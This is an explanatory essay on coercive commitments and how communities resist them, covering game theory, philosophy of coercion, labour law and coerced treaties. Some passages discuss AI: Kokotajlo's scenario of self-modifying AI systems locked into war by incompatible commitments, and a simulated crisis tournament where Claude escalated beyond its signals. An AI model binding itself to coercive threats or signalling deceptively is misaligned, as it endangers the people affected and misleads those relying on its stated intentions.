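# Collective norms and third-party sanctions against coercive commitments

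## Coercive commitments and four ways a community can resist them

A coercive commitment binds one party, in a way that is hard to undo, to harm another party unless that party concedes something. For example, a kidnapping gang might order its guards to kill a hostage at noon unless the ransom arrives, then cut off its own means of countermanding the order. A government might stake its survival on invading a neighbour that refuses to hand over a province. Such commitments matter in crime, commerce and diplomacy because they can force the target to take seriously a threat that nobody would want to carry out.

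A target can resist alone, but communities have also tried to make coercion unprofitable through common rules. Courts and governments can deny legal force to what the coercer extorted. Potential victims can promise one another not to pay. Parties the coercer never harmed can punish it, and can also punish others in their position who decline to help. Such a rule is a norm when most members of a group follow it and those who break it can expect some penalty from the rest. A holdout is a party that breaks the norm by paying, continuing to trade with the coercer, leaving the punishing to others, or continuing to coerce.

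### Commitment in the game of Chicken

The game of Chicken, a standard model of conflict in game theory, shows why someone would want to give up a choice. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep straight. If only one swerves, that driver suffers a small humiliation and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, on an arbitrary scale.

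| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the other swerves, driving straight yields 1 rather than 0; if the other drives straight, swerving yields −1 rather than −10. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing course alone: A drives straight and B swerves, or the reverse. The payoffs do not determine which will occur.

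Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a driver can settle the game by removing the steering wheel. Once A's wheel is gone, only the bottom row of the table remains, so B must choose between −1 and −10, and swerves. The move works only if B can see it and A cannot reverse it. If B removes their own wheel at the same moment, both drivers get −10.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this paradox. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he described the essence of such tactics as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One illustration is a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, which he is more likely to get if his eyes are bloodshot.

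### Threats that bind their maker

Removing a steering wheel commits a driver to one course whatever happens, whereas a threat is conditional, with harm following only if the target refuses. Sometimes the threatener merely announces what it would want to do anyway, as when a country says that it will fight if attacked. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was more interested in threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, either before or after the target refuses. Threatening to ram a car that does not give way and threatening a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour are both of this sort. The threatener still has reason to commit itself, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out.

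*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an undated essay on extortion, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him not to press it. If she remains free to change her mind and cares only about money, Bob can safely refuse, because pressing the button after his refusal would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she has instead wired the button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop, Bob must choose between keeping $9,000 and keeping nothing, so he pays.

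Schelling compared this manoeuvre to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about accidents in which the two parties lost the power to prevent the collision at different times. The coercer leaves the target with the last chance to avoid disaster and makes sure the target knows it.

Timers of this kind are rare, so coercers look for substitutes. They can stake their reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, adds that a coercer can also influence the victim's judgement by leaving the victim unsure what a rational coercer would do, or by being or appearing irrational.

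### The commitment race

Bob surrenders because he compares only the outcomes still open to him and disregards how Alice came to narrow them. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents "consequentialists" if they choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone else's malice produced the options they face. This is a narrower use of the word than in moral philosophy. Kokotajlo describes such agents as bullies because they threaten whenever they expect the target to yield without retaliating. They are also cowards because they yield to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would outweigh the loss. That damage often does outweigh the loss when stakes are low. For example, such an agent would refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if paying once meant paying every week.

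Where stakes are high or reputation counts for little, the argument runs as follows:

1. A consequentialist gives way to any commitment that it learns of before it has made its own.
2. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to those that commit later.
3. Each agent knows this, so each gains by committing early, before it has learned much about the others or thought hard about which commitments are wise.
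4. Commitments made early and in mutual ignorance may be incompatible, and by then nobody can withdraw.

"First" here depends on whether an agent had already learned of the other's commitment when it made its own choice, not on clock time. In Schelling's example of the same trap, two bargainers mail final offers that bind once signed, and each letter arrives after the other bargainer has signed.

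Kokotajlo illustrated the worst case with two advanced AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Both are reasonable standards of fairness, but they can recommend different divisions, and when the systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. A commitment to resist coercion can be as dangerous as a commitment to coerce when the parties disagree about [what coercion is](#).

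An agent in this race has reason to hold back if it foresees a collision. Schelling observed that the possibility of simultaneous commitment deters agents from committing. Kokotajlo accepted that agents would weigh the benefits of further thought but expected the pull towards early commitment to make them act too soon. Neither author measured which effect is stronger, and Kokotajlo labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". Kokotajlo also conceded that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but doubted that this would carry over to machines able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code.

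*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. Reasoning about commitment is different from making a commitment, however. In the middle range of escalation, Claude went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time, which it could not have done if its signals had truly bound it. The tournament is evidence that models understand coercive commitment, but much weaker evidence that they would race to use it.

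### The coercer's calculation

A coercer deciding whether to bind itself has to weigh a possible gain against two kinds of cost. Let G be what it gains if the target concedes, and q the probability that the target does. Let C be the cost of carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Let S be the penalty that outsiders impose for making the threat at all, whether or not it works. Coercion pays on average only if

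qG − (1 − q)C − S > 0.

Rearranging the terms gives the probability of concession that the coercer needs:

q > (C + S) / (G + C).

If q is below that threshold, a coercer who can count does not make the threat.

If G = 10 and C = 5, the threshold with no outside penalty is 5/15, or 1/3, so coercion pays even if almost two targets in three refuse. A penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 9/15, or 0.6. If the community instead voids half the gain, G falls to 5 and the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. If S is at least as large as G, the threshold is at least 1, and coercion never pays, even against a target that is certain to concede.

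The same formula fits Alice and Bob. With $1,000 to gain and $500 to lose, Alice also needs a one-in-three chance that Bob will pay. The essay that supplied the example suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. Schelling denied that this was necessary, since a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes it. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), also sets out to disprove the claim. The formula shows why the rule is partly right. If Alice's button destroyed all of her own money as well, she would need a probability of about 0.91 that Bob would pay. A binding threat of that kind could still work, but few people would dare to make it.

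What triggers the penalty also matters. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion to the essay on Alice and Bob, gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money if she presses hers. Her cost of carrying out the threat rises from $500 to $2,500, and the minimum probability of Bob's conceding that makes the threat worthwhile rises from 1/3 to about 0.71. Such retaliation can never raise this threshold to 1, however severe it is, because a coercer who is sure that the target will concede doesn't expect to suffer it. Only a penalty on the threat itself, or on the gain, can deter that coercer.

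In practice S is an average, so a penalty of 12 that outsiders impose in one case out of three counts as 4 for a risk-neutral coercer. The calculation also assumes that the coercer can estimate q fairly well. An agent that commits early, as in Kokotajlo's race, may be unable to, and it may then carry out a threat it would not have made with better information.

### Four devices

Communities can act on each term that the coercer has to reckon with.

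| Device | What it changes | Effect when G = 10 and C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiding what the coercer extorted | Lowers G | Voiding half the gain raises the threshold from 1/3 to 0.5 |
| Agreeing not to pay | Lowers q | The threshold stays at 1/3, but a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.3 turns an expected gain of 2.5 into a loss of 0.5 |
| Punishment by outsiders | Raises S | A penalty of 4 raises the threshold from 1/3 to 0.6 |
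| Punishing those who do not punish | Keeps the other three in force | If S slipped from 4 to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 |

Voiding works best on gains that need other people's cooperation to be worth anything, such as a treaty right or legal title to land. Outside states' refusal to treat a conquest as legally valid is called non-recognition. Cash that the coercer has already spent is much harder to void.

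A no-payment agreement is a promise among potential victims, or their governments, not to pay extortionists. Schelling pointed out that England once punished people severely for buying off pirates who raided its coast, and suggested half-seriously that immediately locking up a kidnap victim's friends and relatives might make ransom kidnapping unprofitable. The secret ballot similarly makes it pointless to intimidate voters, because they cannot prove how they voted. These rules must be in place, and the coercer must know of them, before it commits to its threat. After that, refusal only ensures that the harm occurs, and the victim who refuses bears it for the benefit of the people whom the next coercer will leave alone.

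In third-party punishment, an outsider whom the wrong did not harm penalizes the wrongdoer. Punishing leaves the outsider worse off, so its threat to punish is doubtful. Schelling saw mutual defence treaties between strong and weak states as an answer to this problem, because the strong state gives up "an embarrassing freedom of choice". Other outsiders may prefer to leave the punishing to someone else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats resistance to extortion as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, and predicts that the most vulnerable parties will contribute most. Benefiting from a norm while leaving others to enforce it is second-order free-riding, and a rule that penalizes it is a metanorm.

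The devices reinforce one another. With half the gain voided and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for voiding alone and 0.6 for the penalty alone. Voiding half the gain also reduces the penalty needed for complete deterrence from 10 to 5.

All four differ from a single victim's refusal, which lowers q only for that victim and may lead the coercer to target someone more likely to give in. They also differ from a coercer's fear for its reputation, which is the coercer's own estimate of the future dealings it would lose and restrains only coercers who expect to need those dealings.

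Whether parties keep to such rules depends on more than penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. A company deciding whether to pay a ransom is in a similar position. Refusing does little to discourage extortion if all its competitors pay, and the company could end up paying just because it wrongly believes they do.

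A norm of refusal can survive a few members who pay. Suppose that three potential victims in ten always pay, the other seven never do, and the coercer cannot tell them apart. Then q is 0.3, just under the threshold of 1/3, and the seven who refuse protect the three who pay. A fourth payer raises q to 0.4, and threats become profitable against all ten, including the six who would refuse and suffer for it. With an outside penalty of 4, the group could tolerate five payers. But if the coercer learns who the payers are, it can threaten them alone, with q equal to 1. The others' refusal then protects only themselves, and only a penalty at least as large as the gain will deter the coercer from threatening the payers.

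## Telling a coercive commitment from a hard bargain

Penalties deter coercion most effectively when they fall on the threat itself, so the people who impose them must be able to recognise a coercive threat. No one disputes that a kidnapping is coercive, but a union that sets a strike deadline also makes a demand, names a consequence and commits itself to carrying it out, as does a seller who names a final price. If members of a group disagree about whether a threat is extortion or fair dealing, some will punish conduct that others defend, and the person they punish may retaliate as if against an unprovoked attack.

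### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern discussion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P wants to stop Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with something that makes A less attractive to Q than holding back.
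4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make P's response less likely.

The same conditions, suitably reworded, cover pushing someone into an action.

Condition 5 implies that a threat the target defies is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers accept this, but a community that wants to deter threats cannot accept it without letting off every coercer whose target stood firm. Some writers distinguish coercion, the completed act, from coerciveness, a quality of the attempt. A norm against coercive commitments has to apply to the attempt.

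Ordinary commerce raises a harder problem, because a sale has the same conditional form as a robbery. A robber and a drug company can both make a person's survival depend on payment. Philosophers therefore compare a proposal with a baseline, the situation the target would be in without it. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber makes a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, when they would normally have come to no harm. A customer who refuses a travel agent goes without a holiday, as before, so the agent's proposal is an offer.

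Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick distinguished what normally happens from what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide every case, but workers would also prefer to be paid without working, so warning shirkers that they will lose their jobs would then seem to count as coercion.

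Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), still the standard work, uses a two-part moral test. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate their rights. The threat is coercive if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer accepted other baselines for other questions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that his analysis needs a moral baseline to judge whether coercion is wrongful, as a community does when it decides whom to punish.

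### A boycott, a strike, a final price and a cut in aid

Four common pressure tactics show how far the choice of baseline matters.

| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what the target has a right to |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers will avoid a grocer until it raises wages | Threat: they usually shop there | No threat: the grocer has no right to their custom |
| Staff will strike unless their pay rises | Threat: they usually work | No threat once their contract has expired; a threat if they promised not to strike |
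| A seller raises a price and calls it final | Threat: the goods used to cost less | No threat, unless the seller had already agreed to the old price |
| A donor will stop aid unless a government changes a law | Threat: the money usually arrives | Depends on whether the donor promised the aid or has a duty to give it |

A community that judged by what usually happens would punish all four, along with most bargaining. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick on these grounds. *Coercion*, a 2026 teaching handout, recounts his argument that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

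A coercer can also create the usual course of events. A state that blockades a port for a year and then offers to lift the blockade in return for an island resembles the slave owner, since by then the blockade is normal. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener reports David Zimmerman's related argument that an offer can coerce if the person making it has blocked the target's alternatives. For example, an employer might offer a badly paid job while preventing the worker from finding another.

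The moral baseline handles the boycott and the final price well, but people who disagree about a donor's duties will disagree about when withdrawing aid is coercive. A donor that cuts off promised famine relief takes away something the recipient could claim, while one that stops a discretionary grant does not. Governments often attach unrelated conditions to money, as when a central government makes highway funds depend on which laws the states pass. A donor may also promise to double its aid if the recipient complies and threaten to cancel it if the recipient refuses. Philosophers call this combination of offer and threat a "throffer", and *Coercive Wage Offers* reports the view that its coerciveness depends mainly on the threat.

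Judging coercion by rights can also lead to a conclusion that most people would resist. Suppose someone finds a swimmer drowning and demands a fortune for an easy rescue. If the swimmer has no right to be rescued, the demand counts as an offer, however repellent. Blackmail raises the opposite difficulty, because reporting a crime is lawful and violates nobody's rights, yet threatening to report it unless the criminal pays seems plainly wrong. Kiener describes theorists who revise the account by also condemning threats that tie a legitimate act to a demand that has no proper connection to it.

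Philosophers who reject moral baselines point out that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, though legitimately. Norm enforcers also make conditional threats, such as "withdraw your ultimatum or we stop trading with you." If a community defined coercive commitments without any moral judgement, its own enforcers would make one every time they acted. Including a moral judgement avoids this problem, but members can then disagree about that judgement.

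### Where existing law draws the line

Hague Convention III of 1907 (U.S. State Department text) barred its parties from opening hostilities without explicit warning, which could take the form of "an ultimatum with conditional declaration of war". The rule concerned only notice, so a government that demanded a province and allowed two days for an answer complied with it. Kleczkowska (2023) writes in *Threats of Force and International Law* that states before 1945 treated threats of war as an ordinary instrument of policy, and that their right to threaten war paralleled their right to wage it.

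Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, bans the threat of force as well as its use. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) stated that if a use of force would be illegal for any reason, so is the threat to use it. A state therefore may not threaten force to obtain territory or to steer another country's political or economic choices. It may announce that it will defend itself if attacked, as long as the defence would be necessary and proportionate.

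This is close to a moral baseline, but it uses law instead of morality. An advantage is that enforcers don't have to measure how frightening a statement was or how fair the demand behind it was. It also allows a binding commitment to resist. But any doubt about whether an act is lawful carries over to the threat. The Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so it could not settle whether threatening to do so was lawful either. And because most lawyers read "force" as armed force, a ruinous economic threat generally falls outside Article 2(4). In one respect, though, the ban is wider than a norm against coercive commitments because, as Kleczkowska points out, a threat of force can violate it without any demand attached.

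In *The Threat of Force in International Law* (2007), the legal scholar Nikolas Stürchler found that the treatment of military threats by states and the UN had until then gone "entirely unexplored". Kleczkowska later collected cases from UN records and found that states do report threats, mostly to the Security Council, but that international bodies seldom do more than acknowledge the report and rarely condemn the threat. Some of these bodies have even backed threats as useful diplomacy. States also often make no complaint. During the crisis of 2017–18, in which the United States promised North Korea "fire and fury", neither government accused the other of breaking Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on threats of force.

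Kleczkowska counted an act only if some state or international organisation had called it a threat of force. Her method therefore leaves out cases in which everyone kept quiet, so it cannot give a rate of objection. If anything, this makes the weak response more striking, since threats that someone reported should be the most likely to draw condemnation.

Ultimatums did not disappear either. The Dutch research centre HCSS, summarising a study by Tim Sweijs, reports waves of them in the 1920s, 1930s and 1990s, with targets complying in almost half of all cases. That rate is well above the one-in-three threshold in the earlier illustration. But governments presumably issue ultimatums when they expect them to work, so the rate does not show how a typical target would respond.

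### Improper threats and Boulwarism

Private law sorts threats in finer detail. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, lets a party cancel a contract if an "improper" threat induced it to agree and left it no reasonable alternative. Wertheimer's test has nearly the same two parts because he worked from American legal reasoning. Threats of crime, criminal prosecution or a bad-faith lawsuit are improper even if the price is reasonable. So is a threat to break an existing contract if that would violate the duty of good faith.

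When the terms of the resulting exchange are unfair, the list also includes threats to do something that would hurt the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat. Alice's button fits this description, but a seller's threat to walk away does not, because the seller keeps the goods. Judges can therefore act against threats of pure harm even when the harmful act would be lawful by itself.

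American labour law went further and condemned a way of making commitments. After a costly strike in 1946, General Electric adopted a bargaining method later known as Boulwarism, named for its vice president Lemuel Boulware. The company asked its local managers what employees wanted, costed a package, and presented the union with a "fair, firm offer". It then promoted the offer to employees through plant newspapers, letters, radio and television, saying that it would hold nothing back and would not change the offer because of a strike. It would still correct the offer if the union pointed to facts the company had overlooked.

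In 1960 the electrical workers' union tested that firmness. Days before the contract expired, a union negotiator proposed moving money already in the package towards unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. The company's chief negotiator replied that, after telling the employees that this was the final offer, "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union struck on 2 October and gave in completely on 22 October. It signed a memorandum before it had seen the full contract.

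In *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the company. Judge Kaufman held that an employer may not bargain on a take-it-or-leave-it basis while publicising its firmness so widely that it can no longer change its position. He said an employer could still open with its best offer, speak to its employees during negotiations, and refuse to haggle or make concessions. Judge Waterman, agreeing, added that a company could advertise its offer as fair but should not advertise that union pressure would never move it.

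General Electric made no threat that was obviously coercive under Wertheimer's test, because its employees had no right to better terms. But it had a statutory duty to bargain with them in good faith, and it gave up the ability to do so by staking its credibility in public. In Schelling's terms, it had thrown away its steering wheel. A community can forbid the race to commit first by requiring parties to remain open to persuasion, but this presupposes that they owe each other negotiations, which strangers in a market usually do not.

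Judge Friendly, dissenting on this point, complained that the labour board had condemned the company's whole attitude instead of naming acts it could avoid in future. Nobody had challenged the fairness of the offer, the parties had reached an agreement, and Congress had expressly said that good-faith bargaining does not require concessions. Friendly would have asked whether the company wanted to avoid reaching agreement, which he thought a more definite standard. A comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, suggested that the company's method seemed able to produce the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently. If so, the ruling prevented some useful bargaining along with the abuse.

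### When two fair-minded enforcers collide

Judges can settle what a word means for everyone in their jurisdiction, but the two machines in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* have no judge to choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. A small example shows how a demand that is fair under one solution counts as bullying under the other.

Suppose two players can agree on any division that gives the first player x, from 0 to 10, and the second y = 10 − x/2. If talks fail, both get 0. Let d₁ and d₂ be these no-deal payoffs, and let m₁ and m₂ be the most each player could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than with no deal. Here m₁ and m₂ are both 10.

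The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (x − d₁)(y − d₂). Here that product is x(10 − x/2), which rises up to x = 10. The first player gets 10 and the second 5, for a product of 50.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best available division that gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (x − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂). Here x must equal y, so x = 10 − x/2, and each player gets about 6.67. The product is lower, at about 44.4.

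The two methods disagree because x is capped at 10. If the line ran on to x = 20, both would recommend (10, 5). Removing the deals with x above 10 does not change the Nash solution, which does not depend on options it would not have selected. The removal does change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it halves the first player's greatest possible gain. People can reasonably disagree about whether such lost opportunities should count.

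If the first player enforces the Nash standard and the second the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, the first asks for 10, which is 3.33 more than the second thinks anyone in that position may demand. The second asks for 6.67, which is 1.67 more than the first thinks proper. Each sees the other as a bully and has committed to punishing bullies. If they swap standards, the first asks for 6.67 and the second for 5, and they can easily satisfy both demands. The danger is greatest when each party sincerely holds the standard that favours itself, which is not rare.

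A fairness standard can reward a threat if enforcers calculate it carelessly. Suppose that the second player arranges for the first to lose 4 if talks fail. The no-deal payoffs become (−4, 0), and the Nash solution moves from (10, 5) to (8, 6). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 6.67) to about (5.88, 7.06). An enforcer that calculated either solution from the new no-deal payoffs would approve the extorted gains as fair. Both solutions need a baseline from before the threat, so enforcers still face the philosophers' problem of choosing one.

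### Bright lines, broad standards and mistaken punishment

One remedy is to punish only threats to push someone below their original no-deal payoff, and to let everyone demand as much as they like. Neither the demand for 10 nor the demand for 6.67 breaks this rule, because each player threatens only to walk away. The talks may still fail, but both sides then lose only the deal and do not go to war. However, the rule permits very greedy demands, including the rescuer's demand to the drowning swimmer. Coercers will also look for harms that the rule doesn't quite cover, as a blackmailer does.

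A broad standard such as good faith catches more of these evasions, but it is slower and less predictable. General Electric's negotiations took place in 1960, the labour board ruled in 1964 and the appeals court in 1969, by which time the company and the union had signed two more contracts. That delay was tolerable because one court could eventually bind both parties. Separate enforcers who each interpret a vague standard for themselves have no common answer even after ten years.

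Mistakes also discourage legitimate demands. Suppose a union has an even chance of winning a gain of 3 by threatening to strike, and will lose 1 if it has to carry out the threat. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Suppose also that outsiders punish coercion with a penalty of 10, enough to deter a coercer who is certain of gaining 10. If enforcers mistake lawful strike threats for coercion more than one time in ten, the union does better not to threaten. If they also overlook three coercers in ten, they must raise the penalty to about 14.3 to keep the same average deterrent, and an error rate above about 7 per cent is then enough to deter the union.

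This is a reason to reserve severe penalties for offences that almost everyone would recognise, such as threats to kill or to invade. Disputes about fair shares call for a milder response, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested one in 2013. Faced with a demand for 10, the second player in the example can accept with a probability of 0.65 and otherwise walk away. The first player then gets 6.5 on average, slightly less than the 6.67 it would get by asking for the division that the second considers fair, so it has no incentive to demand more. The second gets 3.25 on average, compared with 5 for always giving in and 0 for always refusing.

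## Treaties that are void because they were coerced

A state that extorts a treaty usually wants the victim's later governments to keep the terms, courts to enforce them and other countries to respect them. International law now denies it all of this by treating a treaty obtained by unlawful armed force as void. This is an ambitious attempt to remove the incentive for coercion, and it reverses a rule that lawyers had defended for centuries, partly on humane grounds.

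### Why coerced treaties used to bind

Before the First World War, a peace treaty bound the loser even if it had signed under threat from an enemy army. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, finds the case for this rule in the work of the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui. Burlamaqui reasoned that a state unable to rely on its enemy to keep a peace agreement would have no reason to negotiate one, and would be safe only after the enemy's "total and entire destruction". A binding treaty gave the victor a reason to stop fighting and let the loser obtain peace on known terms.

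A century earlier, Hugo Grotius had conceded that nobody could keep the gains of an unjust war with a clear conscience, but he considered this a moral defect in the treaty, not a legal one. Austria, Prussia and Russia could therefore divide up Poland by treaty. European powers used the threat of invasion to obtain privileges from Qing China, including control of more than a hundred "treaty ports".

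The old rule made sense only while war was legal. In the Paris Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as a way of settling disputes, and it became hard to explain why a treaty extorted by war should still bind. When Japan forced China to give up Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise the result, a policy called the Stimson doctrine. In 1938 Czechoslovakia surrendered the Sudetenland to Germany under the Munich Agreement. Within a year Germany had taken Prague and invaded Poland, although Burlamaqui's argument implied that the concession would bring peace.

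### What Articles 51 and 52 require

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of rules for making and ending treaties, came into force in 1980. Under Article 51, if one state coerces another's representative "through acts or threats directed against him", such as by kidnapping a negotiator's daughter until he signs, the consent it obtains has no legal effect. Article 52 covers pressure on the state itself, and voids any treaty "procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the UN Charter.

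"Force" here means armed force, as it does in Article 2(4) of the Charter. At the Vienna conference, delegates from the Soviet bloc and the Global South wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but most industrialised democracies opposed them. The supporters eventually withdrew their amendment in return for a separate declaration that condemned pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic". The conference adopted the declaration by 102 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025). The declaration is not binding, so the compromise left poorer states without a remedy for such pressure. Still, hardly any trade agreement is free of economic pressure, and the drafters feared that governments would plead coercion to escape treaties they regretted.

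Only unlawful force voids a treaty. A state that repels an invasion may dictate terms to the invader, and so may one that acts with the authority of the UN Security Council. In 1994, for example, Haiti's military ruler agreed to step down while American aircraft were on their way. Szalai (2026), in *Peace Treaties in the 21st Century*, explains that the agreement was valid because the Council had authorised force shortly before. Article 75 adds that an aggressor cannot use the Convention to escape obligations that result from lawful measures against it. These exceptions let states that enforce the norm use threats without voiding the agreements they obtain. But Rasmussen points out that Article 52 does not distinguish between aggressors and victims, so a defender that uses more force than it needs risks making the terms it imposes invalid.

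The words "procured by" are the hardest in the article to interpret. Hersch Lauterpacht, who drafted an early version for the UN's International Law Commission, thought a treaty invalid if unlawful force had left a state "reduced to such a degree of impotence as to be unable to resist". A Dutch court took a similar view in 1955 when it refused to apply a 1938 nationality treaty between Germany and Czechoslovakia. A broader reading requires only that the victim would not have signed without the threat, or that the threat significantly influenced its decision.

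The strict reading fits badly with how coercion works. Alice's timer leaves Bob able to refuse and lose everything, and he pays because he can compare the two outcomes. If a treaty were valid whenever the coerced state still had a choice, a threat that worked exactly as intended could produce a valid treaty. The broad reading would void too many treaties, since almost anything a state signs after an invasion is partly a result of the invasion.

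Rasmussen therefore borrows the idea of proximate cause from domestic law, which requires a fairly direct link between a wrong and its result. Suppose an invasion ends in stalemate and both armies go home. Years later, with nobody threatening to fight, the two states settle their border and the former invader gets some of what it wanted. They would never have negotiated without the war, but the war is too remote a cause to void the treaty. This rule gives an aggressor a reason to stop fighting before it starts bargaining, but it also means a patient aggressor may eventually profit.

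### Iceland's complaint against the Royal Navy

The International Court of Justice considered the rule in 1973, seven years before the Convention came into force. Iceland had extended its fishing limit to 12 miles in 1958, and Britain had sent warships to protect its trawlers inside the new zone. In 1961 the two governments exchanged notes in which Britain accepted the limit and Iceland agreed that either side could take any further extension to the Court. When Iceland announced a 50-mile limit, Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear, but wrote that it had made the agreement under "extremely difficult circumstances", while the Royal Navy was using force against it.

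According to Urbanová (2025), *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation*, the judges had little doubt that "an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void" under general international law. But they rejected the complaint because they would not consider so serious an accusation based on a vague charge without evidence. Judge Fitzmaurice added that Iceland had got the better deal. Judge Padilla Nervo dissented, arguing that a great power has many ways to pressure a small one and that the mere presence of the navy inside the fishing limit could be enough.

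Both judges had a point. A state's claim that it was coerced is unconvincing if it gained from the agreement, and a court that voided treaties without evidence of coercion would invite false claims. But the stronger a state is, the less it needs to make its threats explicit, so requiring proof of explicit threats favours states that can frighten others by their presence alone.

### Void and voidable

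Domestic law is less strict than treaty law about coerced agreements. American law makes a contract signed under duress voidable, meaning that it stays in force until the wronged party cancels it. The law in England, continental Europe, India, Japan and South Africa does the same. Chinese law treats some coerced contracts as void, meaning that they never had legal force and nobody has to cancel them.

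Fitzmaurice and Sir Humphrey Waldock, who succeeded Lauterpacht in drafting the rules on treaties, would have let only the coerced state cancel the treaty. The Commission preferred Lauterpacht's view that the treaty was void whatever the victim did. One reason to agree with him is that a state strong enough to extort a treaty can often stop the victim from cancelling it, by keeping troops near the border or installing a friendly government.

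A voidable treaty also gives outsiders no legal reason to treat the coercer's title as false until the victim cancels it, and anyone who has bought land or grain from the coercer may then lose it. If the treaty is void, outsiders can reject the title from the first day. This also protects states the coercer might threaten next, even if the present victim has given up.

The coercer's threshold from the first section, C/(G + C), shows how much this matters. Suppose again that G is 10 and C is 5, and that 4 of the 10 comes from physically holding the territory and 6 from a legal title that others respect.

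| Status of the treaty | Expected gain from a concession | Probability of concession needed |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 10 | 0.33 |
| Voidable, and the victim cancels one time in four | 8.5 | 0.37 |
| Void, and every outsider treats it so | 4 | 0.56 |
| Void, but half the value of the title survives because some outsiders accept it | 7 | 0.42 |

Even complete voidness doesn't reduce the gain to nothing, since the coercer still has the land.

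Article 44(5) of the Convention does not allow the clauses of a coerced treaty to be separated, so those that favour the victim are void along with the rest. Duties that exist independently of the treaty survive, including the aggressor's duty to stop fighting, withdraw and make reparation. The victim may still choose to act as if the treaty were binding. In 1981 the US Justice Department advised that the agreements that had freed the American hostages in Iran were probably void for coercion, but President Reagan honoured them.

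Judges have not always distinguished void treaties from voidable ones. In 2007, the International Court of Justice dismissed Nicaragua's claim that it had made a treaty with Colombia under coercion, because Nicaragua had treated the treaty as valid for more than 50 years. A party can lose its right to cancel a voidable agreement by delaying, but delay should not make a void one valid, so Urbanová finds the court's reasoning unconvincing.

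### Who gets to invoke coercion

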